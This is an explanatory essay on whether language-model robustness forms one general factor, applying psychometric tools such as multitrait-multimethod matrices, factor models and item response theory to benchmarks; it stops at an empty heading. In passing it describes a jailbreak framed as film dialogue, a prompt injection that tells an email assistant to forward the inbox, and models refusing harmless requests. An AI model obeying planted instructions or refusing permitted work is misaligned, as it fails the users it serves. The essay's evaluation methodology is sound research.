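# Is there a general robustness factor in language models, or many separate ones?

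## What robustness means and what a general factor would be

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to answer or continue the text it receives. Its robustness is, roughly, how well its behaviour holds up under conditions less favourable than its developers had in mind, such as oddly worded questions, unfamiliar topics, or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Researchers have built tests for each of these conditions, but they don't yet know whether the scores reflect one underlying quality of a model or several. The methods for answering this question come largely from psychology, where researchers have asked for more than a century whether a single general ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

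The answer matters to anyone who has to rely on a few scores. A hospital buying a chatbot cannot run every test, nor can its auditor or regulator. They need to know whether a model that does well against users who try to trick it will also ignore malicious instructions in a document, or answer consistently when patients phrase things badly. European law will soon require such judgements. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring it. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

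MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, compared 39 models' ordinary safety ratings with their scores under attack, and all of them scored lower under attack. It calls this drop the Resilience Gap. A model that falls from 80% acceptable answers to 60% has a gap of 20 percentage points. Ordinary scores could still predict scores under attack despite the gap. For example, if every model lost exactly 20 points, the prediction would be perfect.

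A problem arises when models lose different amounts. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, compared attacks in a single message with attacks spread over several. The share of successful attacks rose from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro when attacks were spread over several messages, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. The two success rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, some in each direction.

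### Four things called robustness

Kumar and Mishra (2025) surveyed the field in *Robustness in Large Language Models*. They found no standard definition of robustness and concluded that it is "not a monolithic property". Four of the senses they list come up repeatedly.

Consistency under rewording means giving the same answer when a question is phrased differently but means the same thing. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia should name it again when the user asks which city is the seat of the Australian government. A model can be consistent without being accurate, for example by answering Sydney both times.

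Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a medical model trained on English textbooks might receive a message that switches between English and Spanish mid-sentence.

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. A user who is refused bomb-making instructions might ask for them as dialogue in a film script. In a prompt injection, the hostile text is in material the model reads for the user. An assistant summarising someone's email may read a message telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The draft international standard that MLCommons follows, however, treats jailbreaking as the kind of prompt injection that comes from the user.

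Resisting a jailbreak usually means refusing, whereas resisting an injection usually means ignoring the planted instruction and carrying on with the user's task. A model that refuses the whole task resists the injection but still fails the user. Refusal is mostly irrelevant to robustness against rewording and unfamiliar inputs, although a model that declines every version of a question will look very consistent. A model that refused everything would also resist every jailbreak. Over-refusal tests catch this by presenting harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and penalising a model for declining. Refusal strictness, a model's overall tendency to refuse, therefore raises its scores on harmful-request tests and lowers them on over-refusal tests.

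"Safety" is broader than any of these and includes bias, privacy and the harm that arises once people use a system. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and objected that the field uses language that confuses resistance to specific prompts with safety in general. They found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates, which give a trivial lapse the same weight as a dangerous one.

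### Scores, rankings and correlations

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. The scorer applies the rule, and can be a program that matches answers against a key, a classifier, or another language model acting as judge. The construct is the property the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, where the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and the scorer checks for an exact match with the right number. A trait is a lasting property of the model itself. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from scores. A model ranking is the order in which a benchmark places a set of models.

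The figures below describe five invented models. The first two columns are robustness tests and the third is an ordinary knowledge exam.

| Model | Same answer after rewording (%) | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | Knowledge exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 26 | 40 |
| B | 73 | 48 | 50 |
| C | 76 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 83 | 52 | 70 |
| E | 94 | 74 | 80 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when models that score high on one test tend to score high on the other, and zero when the scores have no linear relationship. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. To calculate it, we multiply each model's difference from the average on the first test by its difference from the average on the second, add up these products, and divide by the square root of (the sum of squared differences on the first test × the sum on the second). For rewording and jailbreaks, this gives 500 / √(306 ×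 1,160), or 0.84.

Spearman correlation applies the same idea to rankings and ignores how far apart the scores are. The models rank the same on both tests except that A and B swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Spearman is the safer choice when scores are bunched together on one test and spread out on another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 53 models on benchmarks with very different scales.

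Partial correlation asks what remains between two tests once a third has accounted for all it can. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two robustness tests, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with the exam, the partial correlation is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)).

In the table, r₁₃ is 0.90 and r₂₃ is 0.93. Their product is 0.84, the same as r₁₂, so the partial correlation is zero. Among models with equal exam results, a good rewording score would not help predict jailbreak results. Five models are far too few for reliable estimates. Without model E, the Pearson correlation of 0.84 drops to 0.49.

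### Why two tests might agree

If two robustness tests correlate across a large set of models, one explanation is that models differ in a general robustness trait that raises or lowers every robustness score. Statisticians would represent this trait as a general factor, a single unobserved variable on which all the tests load in the same direction. If this explanation is right, every pair of robustness tests should correlate positively, even when the two tests use different formats and scorers. The correlations should remain when researchers hold capability constant, and they should appear among models from one developer as well as between developers.

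*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) comes closest to this reading. It covers 61 model configurations in 10 languages and finds that safety is "primarily unidimensional", meaning that a configuration that refuses one type of harmful request tends to refuse the others. The pattern is real but narrow, because all the prompts come from a single dataset and the study compares types of harm, not types of robustness. The study also attributes the pattern to a shared mechanism, which correlations across models cannot establish. A developer that invests heavily in safety may train its models against weapons requests and fraud requests separately, and the two scores will still rise together.

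Strictness about refusing requests can also be mistaken for a general safety trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models, two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlate at 0.89. But both correlate at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore also tend to refuse more of these harmless ones.

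General capability is a rival explanation. A model that understands language better may cope with a confusing paraphrase and also recognise a disguised harmful request, without having any separate quality of robustness. If so, robustness tests should correlate with mathematics and knowledge exams about as strongly as with one another, and partial correlations should shrink towards zero, as in the invented table. Some safety tests do look like capability tests. In one example from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right choice is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that reasons poorly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

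Two tests may also agree because they share a method, meaning that they were built or scored in similar ways. If the same judge model scores both tests and favors long, polite answers, long-winded models will do well on both. If shared method explains the agreement, tests of different constructs should correlate when they use the same scorer, tests of one construct should not correlate when they use different scorers, and replacing the scorer should change the ranking. Desai and colleagues report such a case, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark whose rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of refusal tests with free-form answers. Psychologists devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table that crosses several traits with several methods, to separate the influence of trait from that of method.

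The last explanation is that the correlation comes from which models were chosen. A study might include five models from one developer that score about 90 on both tests and five from another that score about 40 on both. Across all ten models, the correlation would be close to 1, even if the two scores were uncorrelated within each group. If this explanation is right, the correlation should shrink within families of related models and change when researchers add or drop a family.

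Scores in real samples do cluster by model family. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how stable 15 models' moral judgements stayed while the models played different characters. The steadiest model scored about 33 times as high as the least steady. Family accounted for nearly all of the variation and model size for none of it, and the Claude models scored far above the rest. Because models in the same family score alike, these 15 are statistically closer to half a dozen independent observations than to 15.

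*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) shows that a correlation can come largely from differences between groups. It tested 10 models in 10 languages. Across the 100 combinations, accuracy on a knowledge exam correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, meaning that higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. A model's unusually high exam score in one language therefore did not help predict how often attacks succeeded in that language. Capability may still matter, because removing the averages also removes any real overall difference between strong and weak models.

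The four explanations can all be partly true of the same data, and the first and last overlap. If one developer's training makes all its models steadier in every respect, the correlation comes from the mix of models in the sample but still reflects a real difference between developers. A hospital could use it to choose between developers, but it would be little help in choosing between two models from the same developer.

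### A label for a sum

In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) reject the view that the term is a vague umbrella. If "robustness" were only a name for several unrelated things added together, a general factor might have nothing to represent. In their account, robustness always relates a target, which should stay stable, to a modifier, which changes, and it holds only over some range of changes and within some tolerance. For rewording, the target is the answer and the modifier is the phrasing; for a jailbreak, the target is the refusal and the modifier is the attacker's prompt. All four senses fit this scheme well, but a model that is robust in one sense may not be robust in the others, just as a raincoat can be waterproof without being fireproof.

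Doctors have long used scores that add up measurements of different things. *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* describes a quick check on newborn babies that the American physician Virginia Apgar proposed in 1952. A clinician gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing effort, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and adds them up. A total of 7 or more means the baby is in good to excellent condition. The score is useful whether or not the five signs correlate. The five signs can be scored in 243 ways but give only 11 totals, and 30 of those ways add up to 7.

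*A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference between such a sum and a trait. In a reflective model, the construct causes the indicators. Each indicator y equals λη + ε, where η is the construct, λ is the strength of its effect and ε is error. Melancholia produces both tiredness and low mood, so the two should correlate. In a formative model, the indicators make up the construct, so η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ, where each γ is a weight and ζ stands for whatever the indicators leave out. Job loss and divorce both add to life stress, but they aren't expected to occur together. Unrelated parts can even be an advantage. *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development* (Westgate and Gomez-Pomar, 2017) argues that in a score for newborns in drug withdrawal, items that correlate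 with one another mostly take up the nurse's time.

If robustness is formative, its parts need not correlate strongly, and there is no reason to expect a general factor. However, the total cannot replace the separate scores. A model that scores 95 on rewording and 45 on prompt injection has the same average, 70, as a model that scores 70 on both, but it is a worse choice for reading strangers' emails. The weights also need to be justified, because data cannot determine how many points of consistency make up for one leaked inbox. A formative score is also unsuited to uses its designer did not intend. For example, *The Apgar Score*, a 2015 statement in the journal Pediatrics, warns doctors that the total does not predict whether an individual baby will die or suffer neurological damage.

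Benchmark makers seldom settle which kind of construct they mean to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks for alignment, with targets such as "harmlessness", were typical examples. About 61% treated their construct as a composite and 37% as a single whole. Only 53% offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, 35% compared it with other tests of something similar, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks also concern capabilities, not robustness. Because 43% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, scores on two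 tests with different names may correlate because the tests contain some of the same questions.

Loose definitions also make disagreements between benchmarks harder to interpret. When two jailbreak benchmarks rank the same models differently, one may be a bad test. Or, as Desai and colleagues point out about benchmarks in general, both may be sound tests of different things with the same name.

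## How to tell a shared trait from a shared method

Psychologists faced this difficulty with "social intelligence", a supposed talent for understanding people. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of it. Three parts of the test correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test. The social test did not seem to measure a separate trait.

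Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat that result as the classic case of a test that failed because it correlated too strongly with something else. Their paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the reasoning behind it into a general procedure, which researchers now apply to benchmarks.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that a score depends partly on the trait and partly on the procedure, such as the question format or the grader. To separate the two, a researcher measures each of several traits by each of several methods and puts all the correlations in one table.

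The table should meet four conditions. First, tests of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity. Second, these correlations should be higher than those between tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should ideally also be higher than those between tests of different traits that share a method. Fourth, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same for every method. For example, if courtesy correlates more with honesty than with poise when classmates rate a child, it should also do so on a written test. The last three conditions concern discriminant validity.

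Campbell and Fiske reviewed the published tables they could find and concluded that tests rarely met all the criteria. In one study, the evidence for a general attitude to authority came almost entirely from interviews. People's attitudes to their fathers correlated at 0.64 with their attitudes to their bosses when an interviewer asked about both. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by a checklist of descriptive traits, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19. Attitude to the boss in the interview correlated at −0.10 with attitude to the boss on the checklist. Animal studies had the same problem. When researchers measured rats' drives with an activity wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of a single drive.

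What counts as method depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone studying how well models recognise disguised harmful requests would treat refusal strictness as method variance, because it raises scores without improving recognition. Someone studying over-refusal would treat that strictness as the trait. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore recommend analysing both sides of the table in the same way, without assuming that either is noise.

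If two methods of measuring a trait do not correlate, both may be poor, or one may measure something else. Campbell and Fiske also allow that the trait may not be a single thing, which is the possibility that matters most for general robustness. Discriminant validity is never complete. Showing that jailbreak resistance differs from mathematical ability does not show that it differs from refusal strictness.

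Benchmarks seldom fit the design, because their makers do not produce every test in every format. Desai and colleagues adapted it by comparing the average correlation between benchmarks of the same concept with the average between benchmarks of different concepts. This loses some protection against mistaking a shared method for a shared trait, because benchmarks of the same concept may also share a format. They therefore also looked at smaller groups of benchmarks that test several concepts in each of several formats.

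### A worked matrix

Suppose that jailbreak resistance and consistency under rewording are distinct traits that correlate at 0.3. We measure each in two ways, with open answers that a judge model scores and with multiple-choice questions that a program checks against a key. The two methods' effects are unrelated to each other and to the traits. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each score follows the same rule:

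score = 0.6 × trait + 0.6 × method + error

The trait and the method each contribute 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance, which leaves 0.28 for error. Two tests of the same trait by different methods correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Tests of different traits by different methods are linked only through the correlation of 0.3 between the traits, so they correlate at 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108. Tests of different traits by the same method also share the method, which raises their correlation to 0.108 + 0.36 = 0.468.

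| | Jailbreak, judge | Rewording, judge | Jailbreak, multiple choice | Rewording, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, judge | 1 | | | |
| Rewording, judge | 0.468 | 1 | | |
| Jailbreak, multiple choice | 0.360 | 0.108 | 1 | |
| Rewording, multiple choice | 0.108 | 0.360 | 0.468 | 1 |

The tests show some convergent validity, since the correlation between tests of the same trait, 0.36, is well above both zero and 0.108. But tests of different traits correlate more highly than that, at 0.468, when they share a judge. A researcher who ran only the judge-scored tests could easily mistake this for a moderately strong general trait. Someone who compared only judge-scored jailbreaks with multiple-choice rewording would find 0.108 and conclude that the traits were almost unrelated. With the whole table, we can divide 0.108 by 0.36 to get the true correlation between the traits, 0.3.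 This works only because the methods are unrelated and all the loadings are equal.

Repeating a test would not expose the problem. A second judge-scored jailbreak test with new questions would correlate at 0.72 with the original, because the two would share both trait and method. The test would look fairly reliable, but the judge would account for half of the consistent variation in its scores.

Many studies of benchmarks begin with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. In this table the weights are equal, and the component accounts for (1 + 0.468 + 0.36 + 0.108) / 4, or 48% of the total variance. With four uncorrelated tests it would account for 25%. If the two traits were unrelated, nothing would influence all four scores, but the component would still account for 43%, because each test would share its trait with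 one other test and its method with another. A large first component is therefore poor evidence of a general trait.

### Factor models

A principal component summarises scores, whereas a factor model proposes a cause for their correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic form:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one language model's scores on p tests, and f is the list of its values on k factors, with k smaller than p. L is a table of loadings with a row for each test and a column for each factor, and e is the list of errors. If the errors are unrelated to the factors and to one another, the model implies a correlation for every pair of tests:

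R = LΦLᵀ + Ψ

R is the table of correlations between tests, Φ is the table of correlations between factors, Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ has the error variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The software searches for the loadings that bring R as close as possible to the observed correlations. Convergent validity means that two jailbreak tests both load on a jailbreak factor, and discriminant validity means that a mathematics test loads on it less. Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading freely, while in confirmatory factor analysis the researcher fixes some loadings at zero in advance, such as those of mathematics tests on the jailbreak factor.

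There are two common ways to represent a domain with several parts. A correlated-factor model gives each part its own factor and lets the factors correlate. A bifactor model gives every test a loading on one general factor and another on a narrower group factor, and keeps all the factors uncorrelated:

xᵢ = λᵢg + γᵢs + eᵢ

For test i, g is the general factor, s is the group factor for that kind of test, λᵢ and γᵢ are the test's loadings on g and s, and eᵢ is error.

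A correlated-factor model and a bifactor model can describe the same data equally well. Suppose there are six tests, two each of jailbreaks, prompt injection and rewording. In a correlated-factor model, if each test loads 0.8 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.5, two tests of the same kind correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and two tests of different kinds correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. In a bifactor model, if each test loads 0.566 on the general factor and 0.566 on its group factor, each shared factor adds 0.566² = 0.32 to a correlation. Two tests of the same kind share both factors and correlate at 0.64, while two tests of different kinds share only the general factor and correlate at 0.32. Because both models predict the same correlations, we could not tell from any number of scores whether there are three related traits or one general trait with three narrower ones beneath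 it.

A second-order model adds a general factor that influences the tests only through the narrower factors. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment in Chinese compulsory education* explains that this is a more constrained version of the bifactor model. The bifactor model will therefore always fit at least as well, and if it fits only slightly better, that is weak evidence for a general trait.

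A more useful question is how much of the total score the general factor accounts for. Omega hierarchical, written ωₕ, answers it:

ωₕ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₚ)² / V

The λs are the tests' loadings on the general factor, and V is the variance of the total score. When the scores are standardised, V is the sum of every entry in the correlation table, including the 1s on the diagonal. In the six-test example, the loadings add up to 3.39 and V is 17.52, so ωₕ is 3.39²/17.52, or 0.66. About two thirds of the variance in the total score comes from the general factor.

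Revelle and Condon (2018), in *Reliability from α to ω*, calculated how much of the variance in the total score on ten anxiety questions came from a general factor. Five questions asked about feelings such as tension and five about feelings such as calm. About 88% of the variance was reliable, but only 59% came from the general factor. Most of the difference came from whether a question was worded positively or negatively, which many researchers would consider a method effect. Another standard way of extracting the general factor gave 45%. The split can't be detected from Cronbach's alpha, the statistic researchers most often report for such scales, which was 0.83.

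Omega hierarchical can also mislead. Software may produce a general factor on which only a few tests load strongly, so each test's loading should be checked. Some programs also reverse tests automatically until all of them load positively, which can exaggerate the general factor, according to R Documentation's *Calculate McDonald's omega estimates of general and total factor saturation*. For example, reversing an over-refusal test would make it correlate positively with tests of refusing harmful requests, but the resulting factor would reflect how strictly a model refuses rather than its general robustness.

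Trait factors and method factors can't be fitted together in the worked matrix, because it has only six correlations from which to estimate eight loadings and a correlation between the traits. Adding traits and methods provides enough correlations, but the model is often still hard to estimate. Marsh and colleagues report that the fullest version, in which traits correlate with one another and so do methods, often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible values such as negative variances, even on artificial data generated from the model itself. Simpler versions are more stable, but they restrict the method effects, for instance by assuming that they are uncorrelated, and experts disagree about which version to use. Marsh and colleagues prefer to estimate correlations free of measurement error and then apply Campbell and Fiske's conditions to those, with a significance test for each.

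### How many factors to keep

Adding factors always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for stopping. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the real data with random numbers. Each principal component has an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it accounts for, with each test contributing one unit of variance. The researcher generates many random datasets with the same number of models and tests, calculates their eigenvalues, and ranks them from largest to smallest within each dataset. The researcher keeps a factor if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. Even in random data, the largest eigenvalue is above 1 because some tests correlate by chance, and it tends to be higher when there are fewer models.

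Parallel analysis guards against counting noise as a factor, but it doesn't show what a factor represents. In the worked matrix, the eigenvalues are 1.94, 1.00, 0.78 and 0.28. In random data on four tests, the second eigenvalue is slightly above 1 on average. Parallel analysis would therefore usually keep only one component, and a researcher might report that the four tests measure one thing, even though two traits and two methods produced the scores.

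Another version of parallel analysis uses only the variance that tests share, and the two versions can disagree, as they did for the safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Researchers usually check measures of fit as well. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how badly a model reproduces the observed correlations, and the comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much the model improves on one in which all the tests are unrelated. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.06 counts as close fit and a CFI above 0.95 as acceptable fit. Neither measure can show whether tests correlate because of a shared trait or a shared method.

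### Models of individual questions

Factor analysis of benchmark scores treats each benchmark as a single number. Item response theory predicts the answer to each question. Its two-parameter model is

P(xₘⱼ = 1) = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))

The left side is the probability that language model m gives the answer the benchmark rewards on question j. xₘⱼ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The model's trait is θₘ. The question's difficulty, bⱼ, is the trait level at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination, aⱼ, is how sharply the chances rise around that level. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

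Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0 and we give it to two models with trait values of −1 and 1. If the question's discrimination is 1, their chances of success are 27% and 73%. If its discrimination is 3, they are 5% and 95%, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of which model we have.

The one-parameter model assumes that all questions discriminate equally:

P(xₘⱼ = 1) = σ(θₘ − bⱼ)

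Under this model, two language models that answer the same number of questions correctly get the same trait estimate, even if they answered different questions correctly. The two-parameter model gives more weight to questions that discriminate well.

The multidimensional model allows several traits:

P(xₘⱼ = 1) = σ(aⱼ₁θₘ₁ + aⱼ₂θₘ₂ + … + aⱼ_Dθₘ_D + dⱼ)

D is the number of traits, and θₘ₁ to θₘ_D are model m's values on them. The discriminations aⱼ₁ to aⱼ_D show how much question j depends on each trait, much as loadings do in factor analysis. The intercept dⱼ is higher for easier questions, and with a single trait it equals −aⱼbⱼ. For example, resisting a disguised request might depend equally on recognising the harm and on strictness about refusing. In the formula, a strength in one makes up for a weakness in the other, so a model with 2 on recognition and −2 on strictness has the same chance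 as a model with 0 on both. This cannot hold at the extremes, because a model that recognised every disguised request but never refused would comply with all of them.

These models can also test whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers to a pair of benchmarks and fitted the one-parameter model to the rest, once with a single trait for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. If separate traits predict the hidden answers better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The method assumes that each benchmark measures only one trait, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to be true of all of them.

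Item response models need many test-takers, and there are few language models. If all the stronger models happen to pass a question and all the weaker ones fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination aⱼ grows without limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how well these estimates hold up by fitting the two-parameter model separately to two halves of its sample. On AdvBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. They kept 68% when the fit included a mild prior assumption that extreme values are unlikely.

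### Noise, narrow samples and related models

All these methods start from observed scores, which contain error. Reliability is the share of the variance in a test's scores that is not error. Revelle and Condon give the formula, which goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, for how unreliability weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

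If two traits correlate at 0.8 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.30, or 0.44. Two short, noisy tests of the same general trait could therefore look like tests of two loosely related ones. We can reverse the formula to recover 0.8, but only if our reliability estimates are right. If we wrongly estimated them at 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected correlation would be about 1.3, which is impossible.

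Reliability is hard to estimate because test scores contain several kinds of error. Asking a model the same questions again shows how much its answers vary by chance, but not how much its score depends on the choice of questions or judge. Generalizability theory estimates the variance from each source separately. Unequal reliability can also look like a method effect. If the judge-scored tests are precise and the multiple-choice tests are noisy, correlations between the two formats will be low even when format has no influence on the scores.

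Reliability also depends on which models are tested. Suppose true differences between models have a variance of 16 and the error has a variance of 4. The reliability is 16/20, or 0.8. If we test only the leading models and their true differences have a variance of 4, the same benchmark has a reliability of 4/8, or 0.5.

Narrow samples weaken correlations even between perfectly reliable tests. If two tests correlate at 0.8 and we choose models so that the spread on one of them is half as wide, the correlation falls to about 0.55. Revelle and Condon describe a Scottish study in which people took the same intelligence test at 11 and again at 80. The scores correlated at 0.66. Children who had scored low were less likely to appear in the later sample, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.73.

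For language models, this means the choice of sample can create or remove a general factor. A study that runs from tiny models to the largest available will probably find that scores on many tests rise together, while a study of a dozen leading models may find very little correlation. Campbell and Fiske considered a restricted range a more serious hazard when it is narrower for some traits than for others. This could easily happen with benchmarks, since nearly every new model may pass an old set of jailbreaks while scores on prompt injection still vary widely.

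Small samples also add uncertainty. An observed correlation of 0.5 among 100 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.63. With 15 models, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.81. If those 15 come from a few families and carry only as much information as six independent models, it runs from about −0.52 to 0.93, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. Desai and colleagues account for this dependence within families by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals.

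Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The set of models also changes quickly, so a factor found one year may not reappear the next. Unlike people, language models have a known size, which strongly affects most of their scores. Kearns argues that when a factor analysis leaves size out, researchers can easily mistake the effect of size for an ability.

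### What a general factor might be

A researcher might find a general factor even with good tests, varied methods and many unrelated models. Psychologists still disagree about what such a factor would mean.

Spearman thought that human test scores reflected a single general ability, which he called g, together with abilities specific to each test. This makes a precise prediction. If tests correlate only because of g, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two tests correlate at 0.72 and the last two at 0.42. For any four tests, multiplying the correlations in matching pairs should then give equal products:

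r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

In the example, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 both equal 0.3024. Spearman found roughly this pattern in real test results and took it as evidence for g.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the evidence was not decisive. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to stand for the causes of test scores. Ten imaginary tests drew on 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. Tests that shared dice had correlated totals. For example, one test used 20 dice, another used 21, and they shared five, which gives a correlation of 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and some students threw all 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary schoolboys. The scores passed Spearman's test for a general factor, although there was none. The expected correlations differed on average by only 0.016 from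 those of a set of tests with a real general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand people to tell the two apart.

Spearman objected that Thomson had prearranged the result. Thomson agreed that the pattern of overlaps was not random, but replied that Spearman's test would still wrongly accept it. Thomson concluded only that the mathematics did not settle whether general ability was real.

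Thomson's later version needed no special pattern. The mind contains a large number, N, of small elements that Thomson called bonds. Test i uses each bond with probability pᵢ, and test j uses each with probability pⱼ. They are expected to share pᵢpⱼN bonds, so their correlation is

pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

A single general factor would produce the same correlation if the tests loaded √pᵢ and √pⱼ on it. For example, a test that uses 64% of the bonds and one that uses 36% would correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 under either theory. *Measuring mental capacity*, a modern comparison of the two, finds that the models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

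Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, defends Spearman. In Thomson's later model any bond can help with any test, so Tredoux regards the bonds as general ability cut into small pieces, and each test's share of them as its loading on g. Tredoux points out that the pattern depends on assuming such bonds as well as on the laws of probability, which Thomson said were enough to produce it. This is a fair criticism of the later model. It applies less well to Thomson's 1916 dice model, in which no die counted towards more than half the tests, but that model needed a deliberate arrangement of the dice.

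Bonds are also hard to test for. Eysenck (1987) suggested that if Thomson was right, a test's loading on g should depend on how many bonds it uses. But nobody knows how to count bonds in a human mind, and Thomson never committed to what they were.

A further possibility is that abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, and reading in turn enlarges the vocabulary. The Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation, called mutualism, in 2006, and Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, discuss it as a third model beside Spearman's and Thomson's. In a simple version, each ability settles at its own starting potential plus a fraction m of the other:

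x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁

Here x₁ and x₂ are the final abilities and K₁ and K₂ the potentials. If the potentials are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). When m is 0.2, the correlation is 0.38. If several abilities all help one another equally, every pair has the same correlation, and a single factor fits the correlation table perfectly even though no common cause acted on the abilities.

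Each account has a counterpart in language models. As in Spearman's theory, a single disposition might support every kind of robustness, perhaps a tendency to check what the user really wants. As with Thomson's dice, different pairs of tests might share different abilities. Jailbreak and injection tests might both draw on the ability to spot suspicious instructions, while injection and rewording tests both draw on careful reading. As in mutualism, a model that learns early in training to handle odd phrasing might learn more from later examples of attacks.

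We cannot tell from a table of scores which of these accounts is right, partly because a factor describes differences between models, not how any one model works. A component that every model has to the same degree could be essential to robustness and still produce no factor, because it causes no differences in scores. Experiments on a single model are more likely to distinguish the accounts. If there is one disposition, strengthening it should improve every kind of robustness. If the tests draw on overlapping abilities, improving one ability should help only the tests that use it. Under mutualism, improving one ability early in training should improve others as training continues, but making the same change to a finished model should not.

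## Factor analyses of capability benchmarks

Language models that do well on one ability test usually do well on others, and this pattern is stronger than it is in people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different mental tests correlate at 0.45 to 0.50 on average, with a general factor accounting for 40% to 50% of the variance. For language models, estimates of the general factor's share range from about 65% to 90%. These language-model estimates come from tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, not robustness. But a factor that strong could easily influence robustness scores too, so capability is the main alternative explanation for any apparent general robustness factor.

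### From three factors to one

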